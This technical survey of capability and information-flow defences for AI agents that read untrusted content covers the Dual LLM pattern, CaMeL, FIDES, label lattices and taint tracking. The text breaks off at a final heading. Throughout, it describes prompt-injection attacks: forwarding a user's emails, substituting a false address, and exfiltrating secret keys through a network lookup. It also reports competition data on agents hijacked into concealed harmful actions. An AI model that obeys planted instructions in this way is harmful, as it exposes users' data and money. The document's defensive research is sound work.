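# Capability and Information-Flow Defences for AI Agents That Read Untrusted Content

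## How text an agent reads can redirect what it does

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop, requesting tool calls and receiving their results until it finishes a task. The tools are ordinary functions that might search a mailbox, open a web page, edit a file or pay an invoice. Much of what they return comes from people other than the user, and any of those people can include instructions meant for the model. Security researchers call planting such instructions indirect prompt injection. If the model follows them, the attacker can use the user's mailbox, files or bank account.

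Developers have mostly responded by trying to make models better at ignoring such text. Capability and information-flow defences are built on the assumption that some planted text will eventually succeed, so they use ordinary software to limit what the model can then do. They draw heavily on older research on operating systems and programming languages.

### The agent loop

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes the loop an agent runs. An application sends the model a description of every available tool and a conversation that starts with a system message (the developer's instructions) and a user message (the task). The model replies with either text for the user or a structured request to call a tool with specific arguments. The application runs the call, appends the result to the conversation as a tool message, and sends the whole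 conversation back to the model. This repeats until the model produces a final answer.

The model doesn't execute anything itself. It outputs tokens, the word fragments that language models work in, and the application's code carries out the request they spell out. That code could block any request, but in the basic loop it blocks none. Tool results also stay in the conversation, so a web page fetched at the second step is still part of the model's input when it picks an action at the ninth.

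Chat formats mark each message as coming from the system, the user, the model or a tool, but these markers are not a security boundary. The application joins the conversation into a single string, and the model processes the markers as more input. Training makes the model likely to treat text differently depending on the marker in front of it, but doesn't guarantee that it will. Ariel Fogel, a researcher at Pillar Security, said at a 2026 conference covered in Infosecurity Magazine's *Infosecurity Europe* that no reliable mechanism enforces different privileges for system prompts, user queries and retrieved content inside one token sequence.

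Databases once had a similar problem, when text typed into a web form could become part of a command. Prepared statements fixed it by sending the command and the user's values separately, so a value can never become a command. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper from researchers at Google, Nvidia and several universities, draws this comparison and finds no equivalent separation inside language models.

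Agents are often supposed to follow instructions in the text they read. A user may ask an agent to do the tasks due today in a to-do app or pay a bill stored in a file, and a blanket rule against obeying tool results would stop the agent from carrying out these requests. The model therefore has to judge which instructions the user would want it to follow, and an attacker can write text designed to make it misjudge.

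### Bob's address

Suppose a user asks an assistant to find Bob's email address in a message channel and send him a note about a meeting. A correct run takes two tool calls, one to read the channel and one to send the email. An attacker who can post in the channel could interfere in either of these ways:

| What the attacker posts | Tool calls that follow | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Read channel, send email | Bob gets the note |
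| A request to forward the user's recent emails | Read channel, send email, read inbox, send email | Bob gets the note and the attacker gets the emails |
| A false address for Bob | Read channel, send email | The attacker gets the note |

The request to forward emails changes the control flow (which tools the agent calls and in what order). The false address corrupts the data flow (which values reach which arguments of a tool call) without changing the control flow. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) uses the same division. The two attacks need different remedies. Fixing the list of tool calls before the agent reads the channel would stop the forwarding but not the false address, because in that attack the agent makes exactly the calls that the user wanted.

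The false address can be given as a plain untrue statement with no instruction in it, so a model trained to spot and ignore commands would find none. *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) gives some evidence of this gap, though its tests covered document processing rather than agents with tools. Attempts to override GPT-4o's instructions succeeded 30% of the time, while attempts to make it accept falsified data succeeded in every trial. Claude Sonnet 5, the most robust of the five models tested, had an average attack success rate of 10.7%, with no successful overrides.

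### Who is trusted

Costa and colleagues state the usual threat model. The user's messages, the system message, the tool descriptions and the choice of model are trusted. The attacker can tamper with data that tools fetch from untrusted sources. They can also observe the effects of some tool calls, such as an email arriving or a request reaching a website, but do not see the model's inputs and outputs directly.

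Under this model, a search of a company database returns confidential, trusted information, while a web search returns public, untrusted information and may itself be visible to outsiders. The defender therefore has to keep untrusted text from steering consequential actions and keep private data from leaving, so several designs label data with its source and permitted readers.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* treats even the model as untrusted, as an operating system treats any program it runs. The trusted parts are the host system, the policy (a rule, run by ordinary code, that allows or refuses a tool call) and the code that enforces the policy. On this view, the protection should hold whether a bad request comes from an injection, a mistake or a misaligned model.

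Trusting tool descriptions looks like the weakest assumption in the usual threat model. Many agents now load tools from outside servers through MCP, the Model Context Protocol, and whoever runs the server writes the description that the model reads. A defence that treats these descriptions as trusted gives no guarantees when one is hostile. The security vendor Ox Security found prompt injection or tool poisoning in 22% of the MCP servers it had flagged as suspicious, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find a New AI Attack Path*. Because that figure covers only servers already under suspicion, it doesn't show how common the problem is overall.

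### How often current models are hijacked

The most detailed public evidence comes from a red-teaming competition, in which outsiders attack a system to find its weaknesses. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a three-week contest run by the security company Gray Swan AI with government institutes and major AI developers. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, across 41 scenarios covering tool use, coding and control of a computer's screen. To succeed, an attack generally had to make the agent take a specified harmful action and leave no sign of it in the final reply to the user. Participants succeeded 8,648 times, with success rates ranging from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro.

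These percentages may overstate the risk in some ways and understate it in others. The contestants saw the whole conversation and knew exactly which tool call to aim for, which real attackers rarely do, and Dziemian and colleagues call the results an upper bound on vulnerability within a single turn. But counting every failed experiment as an attempt lowers the rates, as does the concealment rule, which excludes hijacks that showed in the final reply. A harmful action such as a bank transfer does damage even if the reply mentions it. Counting harmful actions whether or not they were concealed, the rate was about 16% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and between 1% and 3% for the most robust models, such as Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.

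For an attacker who needs only one success, the number of scenarios in which any attack works matters more. At least one attack worked on Claude Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the final results, and on Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. Successes accumulated at a roughly constant rate as contestants made more attempts, with no sign that they were running out of ideas. One template, with small edits, worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models.

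All of those models date from 2025. The competition has since become a recurring event, and the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists rounds up to August 2026. Newer models resist old attacks much better. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) reports that attacks carried over from the competition succeed less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models and some Claude models. In the transfer test by Dziemian and colleagues, the success rate was 45% against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% against Gemini 3 Pro, though the two tests may have used different sets of attacks.

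That is real progress, but replayed attacks are easier to resist than new ones. The organisers gave developers the attacks on their own models to help them improve those models, so a low score on familiar attacks is weak evidence of resistance to new ones. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* itself warns that more capable models might stay vulnerable to attacks that adapt to them.

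Other tests have found higher rates of compromise. *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark from October, found that an average of 19.6% of attacked runs across 19 models ended in compromise, as judged by another language model. The average includes small and older models, so it isn't a fair estimate for the best systems. However, newer or more capable models were not consistently safer. GPT-5 was compromised in 26.3% of attacked runs, compared with 8.4% for the much smaller GPT-5-Nano.

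Attacks outside the laboratory still look fairly crude. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* (2026) covers scans of public web pages by Google and the security company Forcepoint. Google measured a 32% relative rise in malicious injections between November 2025 and February 2026. Neither company found sophisticated coordinated campaigns, although Forcepoint found a page with complete payment instructions aimed at agents that can spend money.

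Even a simple attack can succeed when the application permits too much. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes an attack demonstrated on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in which a code file contained a hidden instruction to read secret keys and send them out inside a network address lookup. Claude Code required human approval for many commands that could send data out, but not for the one that triggered the lookup.

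### Changing the model or limiting it from outside

Peters-Gill and colleagues sort defences by where they act. Model-level defences train the model to give less weight to instructions in retrieved content; *SecOPD* (2026) is a recent example. Input-level defences change what the model receives by filtering out suspicious passages, marking untrusted text, or repeating the user's request after it. System-level defences restrict the agent with code outside the model, for instance by separating the model that plans from the model that reads untrusted content, or by checking each tool call against a policy.

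Training and filtering often fit into an existing agent with little redesign, and the competition results suggest that they can make successful attacks much rarer. They can't guarantee protection, because both generally depend on learned behaviour that a persistent attacker can probe. Dziemian and colleagues note that adaptive attacks have already beaten defences whose reported attack success rate was once zero. An agent may also process thousands of outside messages a day, and at that volume a failure rate well under 1% still produces failures.

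A check outside the model can block an attack however persuasive the attacker's message is. In the Bob example, the application could refuse to send any email whose recipient address came from the message channel. This rule depends only on where the address came from. But Bob's real address also came from the channel, so the rule would block the user's task along with the attack. Much of the research on these defences is about allowing the legitimate request while still blocking the false address.

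Practitioners also use much coarser rules of this kind. The software developer Simon Willison coined the term "lethal trifecta" for the combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. The assistant in the Bob example has all three if it can also read the user's inbox. According to Infosecurity Magazine, Meta's "Rule of Two" would allow an agent at most two of the three in any session that does not require human approval.

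Both rules limit the consequences of a hijack without relying on the model to resist it, and a developer can apply them with a short checklist. But they treat the whole session as one unit and can't distinguish a harmless email from a leak. They also don't cover every attack. Fogel called them useful heuristics and pointed to attacks that work with only two of the properties present. An agent that can't send data out, for instance, can still delete files on an attacker's instructions.

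### AgentDojo

Most of the designs in this field have published results on the same benchmark, *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024). It simulates four environments with working tools and dummy data. A user task is a request such as paying a bill, and an injection task is an attacker's goal such as sending money to the attacker's account. The benchmark pairs every user task with every injection task in the same environment and places the attacker's instructions in data that the agent will read while doing the user task.

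The first version had 97 user tasks, 27 attacker goals and 629 pairs. Version 1.2.1 has 949 pairs by the count in *SecOPD*, which works out at 35 goals, with all the growth in the Workspace suite. (Costa and colleagues count 36.)

| Suite | User tasks | Attacker goals | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace (email, calendar, files) | 40 | 14 | 560 |
| Slack (messages, web pages) | 21 | 5 | 105 |
| Travel (bookings) | 20 | 7 | 140 |
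| Banking (payments, statements) | 16 | 9 | 144 |
| Total | 97 | 35 | 949 |

Benign utility is the share of user tasks that the agent completes when no attack is present. Attack success rate is the share of attacked runs in which the agent achieves the attacker's goal. Debenedetti and colleagues also define utility under attack, the share of attacked runs in which the agent completes the user's task without harmful side effects. Ordinary code computes all three from the agent's output and the state of the environment, for example by checking whether a payment went through. The researchers avoided using a language model as judge because an injection that hijacks the agent might also hijack the judge.

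The scores need careful interpretation. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) points out that some injections overwrite content the task depends on, so an agent can lose utility under attack simply because the bill it had to pay is no longer there. Costa and colleagues found runs that the benchmark scored as successful attacks even though a policy had blocked the tool call. Debenedetti and colleagues meant the benchmark to grow with new attacks written against each defence, but many evaluations use its stock attacks. If none of those succeed, that is only weak evidence that the defence would stop an attacker who has studied it.

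Benign utility scores overrate designs that fix their plan early when the tasks never require a change of plan. *AgentDyn* (2026) keeps AgentDojo's structure, but every user task requires the agent to replan in response to what it finds.

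## Separating the model that plans from the model that reads

In an ordinary agent, the model that reads a stranger's message also chooses the next tool call. Willison's blog post *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (April 2023) proposed splitting these jobs between two models, so that a message could fool the model that reads without reaching the model that plans. Later systems build on this pattern, including CaMeL, which runs the plan as code and checks every value, and FIDES, which hides untrusted results and reveals them in restricted form.

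### The Dual LLM pattern

The privileged model takes the user's request, plans the work and requests tool calls, but never reads untrusted content. The quarantined model reads that content, such as emails and web pages, but has no tools and only returns values. Willison advises expecting this model to go rogue at any moment. An ordinary program, which he calls the Controller, sits between the two models, runs the tools and stores the results.

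The program must never pass the quarantined model's free text to the privileged model, because an injection can make the quarantined model write another injection. Instead, it passes an opaque variable, which is a name that stands for stored text. In Willison's example, a user asks for a summary of their latest email. The privileged model requests the email, which the program fetches and stores as `$VAR1`. The privileged model then requests a summary of `$VAR1`. The program puts the email's text into the quarantined model's prompt and stores the resulting summary as `$VAR2`. The privileged model writes a reply containing `$VAR2`, and the program fills in the summary on the user's screen.

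Willison allowed one exception, for cases where the quarantined model has to pick from a fixed set of categories. The program can then check that the answer is one of them and show it to the privileged model. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) points out that this lets the pattern complete some tasks whose next step depends on untrusted data.

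The planning and reading roles can use the same model, as they did when Costa and colleagues tested FIDES with GPT-4o. The roles differ in the text they receive and the tools they can call. A developer can also choose a smaller model for reading. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* shows GPT-4o mini in that role in Agent Framework, the company's toolkit for building agents.

Some designs are called "dual-LLM" even though the privileged model reads the quarantined model's output. *ORBIT* (2026), a framework for testing multi-agent systems, includes a defence of this kind, in which the privileged model reads the quarantined model's summary of each tool result. The quarantined model is told to copy out only plain facts, such as filenames and numbers, but nothing enforces this. If an injection survives the summary, it reaches the model that has access to the tools.

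### Passing values by name

Costa and colleagues wrote the variable mechanism out as an algorithm. The program keeps a conversation history, which it sends to the privileged model, and a separate memory, which it does not. It then handles each message according to its type:

1. When the user makes a request, the program adds it to the history and queries the model.
2. When a tool returns a value *v*, the program creates a fresh name *x*, stores *v* in memory under *x*, and adds only *x* to the history. It then queries the model again.
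3. When the model requests a tool call, the program replaces each variable in the arguments with its stored value, leaves any text the model wrote itself unchanged, and runs the call.
4. When the model gives a final answer, the program ends the run.

The substitution in step 3 affects only the call sent to the tool. The history keeps the version with the names, so the model doesn't see the hidden values when it rereads its own requests. The program can also use constrained decoding, which restricts a model's output to a given format, to stop the model from inventing names.

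The algorithm does not include a quarantined model, but adding one as a tool produces the Dual LLM pattern. The privileged model then sends the quarantined model a question and a variable, and the program stores the answer in a new variable.

The privileged model can do a surprising amount with names alone. In one run, the user asked the agent to find the Slack channel with the fewest messages and add Alice to it. The implementation by Costa and colleagues gives every message its own names, so the model could pick the channel with an empty list without reading anything. Outsiders still have a little influence, since anyone who posts in a channel makes its list longer. Some of the implementation's names also include a field name from the tool result, such as the name of a hotel, which is safe only if an attacker can't choose it.

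### Bob's address, step by step

In the earlier example, the user wants the agent to find Bob's address in a message channel and send him a note about a meeting. With both models in place, the run goes like this:

| Step | New to the privileged model | What it requests | What the quarantined model sees | What the program does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The user's request | Read the channel | Nothing | Stores the posts as `#posts` |
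| 2 | The name `#posts` | Find Bob's address in `#posts` | The question and every post | Stores the answer as `#address` |
| 3 | The name `#address` | Send the note to `#address` | Nothing | Sends the note to the stored address and stores the mail tool's response as `#result` |
| 4 | The name `#result` | Nothing more; it writes a reply | Nothing | Shows the reply to the user |

At step 4 the privileged model can't check whether the email was sent, because here too it receives only a name for the mail tool's response, not its contents. FIDES reduces this problem by hiding only untrusted results.

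Suppose an attacker has posted a request to forward the user's recent emails. The quarantined model reads it at step 2 and may follow it fully. But the model has no tools, and the program doesn't look for tool calls in its output. If the model writes a perfectly formed request to read the inbox, the program only stores it as text under `#address`. The privileged model sees the same name that it would have seen without the attack, so the post can't change that model's next request. When the program tries to send Bob's note, the mail tool rejects the text as an invalid address, so the attacker has blocked the note but hasn't obtained any emails.

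This works only if the text has no other route to the privileged model. Error messages are easy to overlook, but the mail tool might quote the invalid address in full. The algorithm hides errors along with other tool results, but a developer who sends them straight to the model to help it recover would reopen that route. Willison called his own solution "pretty bad", partly because a single feature that leaked untrusted text to the privileged model would waste all the effort.

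*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adds the condition that no part of the control flow may depend on the quarantined model's answers. If the plan deletes a file whenever the quarantined model answers yes, an attacker who controls the answer can get the file deleted without changing the plan.

Costa and colleagues tested variable passing on AgentDojo without a quarantined model or policy checks. With GPT-4o, an ordinary agent carried out 152 injections and the variable-passing agent carried out none. Their count excludes attacks that only changed the wording of a reply, such as one that made the agent recommend a particular place. The restriction also reduced the share of tasks completed when there was no attack, from 75% to 47.5% in the Workspace suite and from 93.3% to 38.1% in Slack.

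Even those scores probably overstate what the variable-passing agent can do. The researchers classify every travel task as needing more than variables, yet the agent scored 43% on these tasks, partly by guessing which hotels had good ratings. With o1, a reasoning model, it scored 2% on them.

### The false address still works

If the attacker instead posts a false address for Bob, the quarantined model may return it while still following its instructions, since the user asked for Bob's address and the channel contains one. The program stores the false address as `#address`, the privileged model issues a request to send the note to `#address`, and the attacker receives the note.

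The separation may make this attack harder to notice. An ordinary agent would see the address and might flag an unfamiliar domain, but the privileged model sees only a variable name. Checking the format doesn't help, because the attacker's address is valid.

Google DeepMind's CaMeL paper identified this weakness. In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, Willison (2025) accepted it as a flaw in his design that he hadn't known about. In the paper's example, the user asks the agent to send Bob a document he requested at a meeting, and the quarantined model extracts the document's name and Bob's address from the meeting notes. Someone who can tamper with the notes could therefore choose which document the agent fetches and who receives it, without changing a step of the plan.

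*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) presents a machine-checked model of agents that assumes worst-case injections. In its version of the Dual LLM pattern, an injection can only corrupt the quarantined model's answer, but the attacker decides how that answer depends on everything in the query, including any secrets. The answer can therefore leak data as well as mislead.

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes how this could happen in an email assistant. The quarantined model drafts a reply to an outsider, using private information it needs for the task. An injection in the outsider's email could make the quarantined model hide other private details in the draft as non-printing characters, and the privileged model would then send the draft without seeing it.

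Text shown to the user carries similar risks. Willison noted that a reply could include an image whose web address contains private data, and displaying the image would send that data to the attacker's server. He recommended limiting links and images to approved sites. This would not stop replies that persuade the user to copy the data out by hand.

A rule against emailing addresses taken from the channel would stop the false address, but the program can apply that rule only if it records where `#address` came from. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) therefore combines two defences. Separating the models stops an attacker from controlling which tools the agent calls, and labelling data stops the attacker's values from reaching sensitive arguments.

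### Other ways to limit untrusted text

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe six designs, including the Dual LLM pattern. All follow the principle that untrusted input, once an agent has read it, must not be able to trigger an action with harmful side effects. The designs differ in how much influence planted text can still have and how much useful work they prevent.

| Design | How it works | What planted text can still influence | What it rules out |
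|---|---|---|---|
| Action-selector | The model picks from predefined actions and never sees the results | No choice of action | Any task where the model must read a result |
| Plan-then-execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before reading anything | Arguments that the plan leaves open | Choosing a tool in light of an earlier result |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer | The treatment of the document that contains it | Tasks that don't divide into separate judgements |
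| Dual LLM | The planner handles untrusted data only by name | Values that the quarantined model returns | Tasks whose steps are written in untrusted data |
| Code-then-execute | The model writes a program that calls tools and quarantined models | Values that the program passes along | Tasks whose steps the model can't write in advance |
| Context-minimisation | The system removes the user's prompt before the model writes its reply | The query or summary already made from the prompt | Replies that depend on details lost in that step |

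Plan-then-execute and the Dual LLM pattern both stop an injection from adding a tool call, but they differ in which arguments an injection can influence. In plan-then-execute, a model can read tool results while filling in the gaps in its plan. If the user asks the agent to email today's schedule to their boss, the plan can set the boss's address before the agent opens the calendar, so an injection in the calendar could change the body of the email but not the recipient.

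The more details a plan leaves to be filled in after the agent reads untrusted content, the more an attacker can influence. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider a file assistant that has committed to using only the commands for finding and moving files. An injection could still make it search for sensitive files and move them to a public network drive. With opaque variables, the privileged model writes the search terms and destination itself whenever the user's request supplies them, and an injection can't alter them.

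Map-reduce limits the damage further for the same assistant. A separate, isolated model reads each file and answers a yes-or-no question, such as whether the file is an invoice, and the controlling model acts on the answers without seeing the contents. An attacker who controls one file can get that file put in the wrong folder but can't affect how the assistant treats any other file. The approach suits sorting and filtering, where a short answer is enough, but not a request to explain how several reports contradict one another.

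Tasks that require frequent changes of plan are harder for all these designs. A database agent that can't read its query results, for example, can't judge whether they answer the user's question. *Twin Agent* (2026) similarly argues that a plan made at the start isn't well suited to software engineering, where an agent has to keep inspecting feedback and revising its approach.

Context-minimisation deals with a different source of attack, the user's own prompt. Willison's pattern trusts everything the user enters, so it offers no protection when a user pastes in text from an attacker's website. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of a customer who tries to talk a car dealer's chatbot into a large discount. The system turns the request into a database query and then deletes the customer's words, so they can't influence the model when it writes the quote.

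Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubt that general-purpose agents built on current language models can offer reliable guarantees, and recommend combining these patterns in application-specific agents. In the safest design they consider for a coding agent, a quarantined model converts outside documentation into a strictly formatted list of functions, with each name limited to, say, 30 characters. The coding agent loses the explanations and examples that programmers normally rely on. Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, suspected that even this format might not be strict enough, because an attacker could invent a function name that reads as an instruction.

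## Labels that record where data came from and who may see it

Information-flow control records where data came from, which lets the program stop the false address for Bob. Each piece of data carries a label, ordinary code computes a new label whenever the system combines data, and the system checks the labels against a policy before it runs a tool call.

The approach is fifty years old. *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (Denning, 1976) pointed out that most systems of the time controlled who could open a file but not where its contents went afterwards. A user without access to a secret file could still read its contents if a program with access copied them somewhere less protected.

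### Denning's lattice

Denning gave every object, such as a file or a program variable, a security class, which researchers now usually call a label. She defined an order on these labels, in which A → B means that information labelled A may flow into an object labelled B. For example, unclassified information may flow into a secret file, but secret information may not flow into an unclassified one. Information flows from one object to another whenever the first affects the value of the second, so calculations count as well as copies.

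The order has to be consistent, so if A may flow to B and B may flow to C, then A must be allowed to flow to C. Otherwise a program could get around the rule by sending the data through B. Some labels have no order between them. For example, medical records may not flow into a file meant for financial records, or financial records into one meant for medical records, but both may flow into a file cleared for both kinds.

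When a program computes something from two inputs, the result gets the join of their labels, written A ⊔ B. Two conditions define it:

- A → A ⊔ B and B → A ⊔ B, so the result is at least as restricted as each input.
- If A → C and B → C, then A ⊔ B → C, so the result is no more restricted than it has to be.

A lattice is a set of labels with an order and joins like these. Denning's also has a lowest label, which suits constants. The join doesn't depend on the order in which data arrives, so a system can keep one running label without remembering every input. Denning also dealt with information that leaks through the branch a program doesn't take, which is harder to track than copying.

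### Trust and permitted readers

Costa and colleagues use two lattices for agents. The integrity lattice has two labels, trusted and untrusted. Untrusted is at the top because the order ranks how restricted data is, not how good it is. Joining trusted and untrusted data therefore gives untrusted data.

For confidentiality, the label is the set of people who may read the data. Data with reader set S may flow to a place with reader set R only if everyone in R is also in S. The label on combined data, called the join, is the intersection of the reader sets, because a person should see the combination only if they may see both parts. If A, B and C may read one piece of data and B, C and D may read another, only B and C may read the combination.

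Suppose Alice's agent reads a private file of hers, which she and Bob may read, and a public web page. It then writes a summary of both. Each label has a trust part and a reader part, and the system joins the parts separately:

| Data | Trust | Permitted readers |
|---|---|---|
| Private file | Trusted | Alice, Bob |
| Web page | Untrusted | Everyone |
| Summary | Untrusted | Alice, Bob |

The summary might contain private facts from the file and planted text from the page, so it takes the restrictions of both.

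Costa and colleagues give two basic policies. The trust rule permits a consequential call, such as sending an email, only if the call and all its arguments are trusted. The reader rule permits a call to send data out only if everyone who will see the data is one of its permitted readers. Here is how the two rules treat three calls that the agent might request after writing the summary, if everything in those calls carries the summary's label:

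| Requested call | Trust rule | Reader rule | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up a date from the summary in Alice's calendar | Doesn't apply, because a lookup changes nothing | Passes, because only Alice can see the query | Proceeds |
| Email the summary to Bob | Fails, because the summary is untrusted | Passes, because Bob may read it | Refused |
| Search the web for a sentence from the summary | Doesn't apply | Fails, because outsiders can see the query | Refused |

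If the system enforced only the reader rule, it would send the email to Bob. No secret would reach the wrong person, but text from the web page might have prompted the email or supplied part of it. The reader rule doesn't stop an injection, though it limits where the attacker can send private data. The trust rule alone would let private data leave, but only through calls shaped by trusted input, so Costa and colleagues treat such releases as intentional.

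### One label for the whole conversation

The simplest agent built on these ideas keeps a single label for everything the model has read. Costa and colleagues describe it as a small change to the ordinary agent loop:

1. The conversation starts with the system and user messages, which are trusted and public by default.
2. When a tool returns a result, the program adds it to the conversation and joins its label to the conversation's label.
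3. When the model requests a tool call, the program gives the call and every argument the conversation's label.
4. The program checks the policy, and either runs the call or aborts the run.

Once any untrusted text enters the conversation, the program blocks every consequential call. In the Bob example, the agent can't send the note after reading the channel. This stops both the forwarding attack and the false address, but the agent also fails at its task when there is no attack.

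The label can only become more restrictive. Suppose Alice asks her agent to prepare for a meeting, and it opens three ordinary documents:

| What the agent reads | Label of that item | Conversation's label afterwards | What the agent can no longer do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice's request | Trusted; everyone | Trusted; everyone | Nothing yet |
| A budget shared with Bob | Trusted; Alice, Bob | Trusted; Alice, Bob | Search the web, or email anyone except Alice and Bob |
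| A contract shared with Carol | Trusted; Alice, Carol | Trusted; Alice | Email Bob |
| An email from Dan, an outsider | Untrusted; Alice, Dan | Untrusted; Alice | Book a room, edit a file or send any email |

By the end, the agent can do little except look things up in Alice's own accounts and answer her. It can't book a room, even if Dan's email has nothing to do with rooms. It could have booked the room before opening the email, so the order of the steps can affect whether the task succeeds. Starting a new conversation would reset the label, but the agent would lose everything it had read.

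Older systems had the same problem. Denning describes ADEPT-50, a time-sharing system that gave each running process the join of the labels of all the files it had opened, and never lowered that label. Security researchers call this gradual build-up of restrictions "label creep".

### Why a model's output inherits every label

In a conventional program, the line `c = a + b` shows that `c` depends on `a` and `b` and not on `d`. A language model has no such line, because each token it writes can draw on any earlier part of the conversation, and the weights that determine which parts matter aren't readable rules. An agent's email to Bob might depend entirely on Alice's request, or a phrase on a web page might have changed the recipient.

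Costa and colleagues give each model response the join of the labels on everything in its input. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* calls label propagation through language models an open problem and warns of a "label explosion", in which every piece of data ends up with every label and the labels stop being useful.

*Sightline* (2026), which studies how data moves through applications that call language models, describes the trade-off in labelling a model's outputs. Joining all the input labels never misses a real flow, but it also restricts outputs because of data the model never used. Leaving some inputs out gives more useful labels, but may omit an input that mattered. For an agent, unnecessary restrictions block legitimate tasks, while a missed input can let an attack through.

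### Answering again without the untrusted documents

*Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models* (Siddiqui, Gaonkar and colleagues, 2024) presents a way to drop labels without trusting the estimate of what the model used. In one example, a user asks for the population of New York City, and a search returns a trusted page that gives 8.4 million and an untrusted page that gives 8 million. If the model answers 8.4 million, it probably didn't need the untrusted page, but the ordinary join would still label the answer untrusted.

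Their system works as follows:

1. The model answers the question using all the documents.
2. The program considers a more permissive label and sets aside every document that this label doesn't cover.
3. It measures how likely the model would have been to write the same answer from the remaining documents, and accepts the label if the loss is small enough.
4. The model answers again from the remaining documents alone, and the program returns only this second answer.

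The test in step 3 is U(answer | all documents) − U(answer | remaining documents) ≤ λ. U is the negative of perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is under the model, and the developer chooses the tolerance λ. A higher λ gives more permissive labels but allows the second answer to differ more from the first.

Step 4 provides the security because the model that writes the final answer never sees the documents set aside. In step 3, the program may misjudge which documents mattered, whether by its own error or because an attacker misled it, but that makes the answer worse, not unsafe. A small leak remains because the choice of label depends on documents that the program then removes. Denning had already warned that a change of label can reveal information.

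Siddiqui and colleagues tested the method with two Llama-2 models, which are several generations old. The test closest to agent use had 40 handwritten conversations, and a better label was possible in 20 of them. The method found it in 17 cases with the 7-billion-parameter model and 19 with the 70-billion-parameter one. Asking the model which documents it had used worked in 9 and 16 cases, respectively. The second answers stayed close to the originals when the trusted documents were sufficient, but were much worse when they weren't.

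A larger test on news articles went less well. A better label was possible for 647 of the 3,465 questions, and the method found it for 57% of these when using the smaller model but only 39% when using the larger one. According to the paper's summary, the method gives an improvement in at least half of the cases on every dataset, but that isn't true of the larger model here.

Each label the program tries needs another model call. This adds a few calls if the only labels are "trusted" and "untrusted", but in the worst case the number of calls grows exponentially with the number of documents. An attacker can also add distracting text that stops the system from finding a better label, which blocks the agent's work without hijacking the agent.

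The biggest limit of searching for a better label is that a trusted source has to contain the answer. Bob's address appears only in the message channel, so removing the channel removes the address. If a developer knows in advance that an answer must be trusted, retrieving only trusted documents is simpler. The search is most useful when nobody knows yet how the output will be used, as with an email that someone may later forward.

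### Tracking influence by meaning

An agent might summarise a page, translate the summary and put one sentence of it in an email. *Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes NeuroTaint, a system for tracing such paths. It analyses the log after a run has finished, so it can help an investigator find which page influenced the email but can't stop the email from being sent.

NeuroTaint checks the arguments of each sensitive tool call for signs of untrusted content. It first searches for a unique marker string that it attached to the content when the agent read it. If the marker is missing, it looks for overlapping text, and then for similar meaning, which it measures by turning both texts into lists of numbers and comparing them. It repeats the comparison on small chunks of the source, since comparing against a whole long page could miss a single planted paragraph.

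Content can also change what an agent does without appearing in the arguments. A planted "policy update" might make the agent forward a customer's message that contains none of the policy's words. When the text comparisons find nothing, NeuroTaint asks another language model whether the agent would still have made the call if the suspect source had contained something neutral. The answer is that model's judgement, and the confidence it states is not a calibrated probability.

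To test the system, Cai and colleagues wrote TaintBench, a set of 400 scenarios across 20 agent frameworks. In half of the scenarios, untrusted content is supposed to reach or influence a sensitive call, and in the other half it isn't. GPT-4.1 mini served as the agent, and each scenario's verdict was the majority result from five runs.

| | NeuroTaint | FIDES-style checker |
|---|---|---|
| Real connections found, out of 200 | 187 | 108 |
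| False alarms, out of 200 | 16 | 106 |
| Precision (share of alarms that were right) | 92.1% | 50.5% |
| Recall (share of connections found) | 93.5% | 54.0% |

In ten of NeuroTaint's 13 misses, repeated paraphrasing or storage in memory had made the content hard to recognise. In the other three, the content had changed the agent's decision but left little trace in the arguments. Most false alarms came from calls that shared a topic with an untrusted source or used facts the model could have known anyway.

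The comparison is poor evidence against conservative labels. A checker that raised an alarm in all 400 scenarios would have had 50% precision and 100% recall, which is better overall than the FIDES-style checker's result. Joining every input label should catch any flow within a single conversation, yet this checker missed 92 connections, although only 30 scenarios involved content crossing between sessions or agents. It raised no alarms in four of the frameworks. On two older benchmarks that score unsafe actions, the two systems scored almost the same.

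NeuroTaint's score also needs caution. Its developers wrote the benchmark, and *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of methods for tracing agent behaviour, lists both NeuroTaint and FIDES as not yet peer reviewed. NeuroTaint's recall fell to 54.7% with Claude Opus 4.6 as the agent. Cai and colleagues attribute the drop to stronger models refusing some attacks before the sensitive call, which would leave nothing to detect, but the score doesn't separate those refusals from real misses.

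Even 93.5% recall would be a weak basis for blocking attacks. Cai and colleagues fixed their scenarios before comparing the detectors, so the test doesn't include an attacker who keeps rewording a message until NeuroTaint misses it. Rewording doesn't change a conservative label, because that label depends only on where the text came from.

### Graded labels

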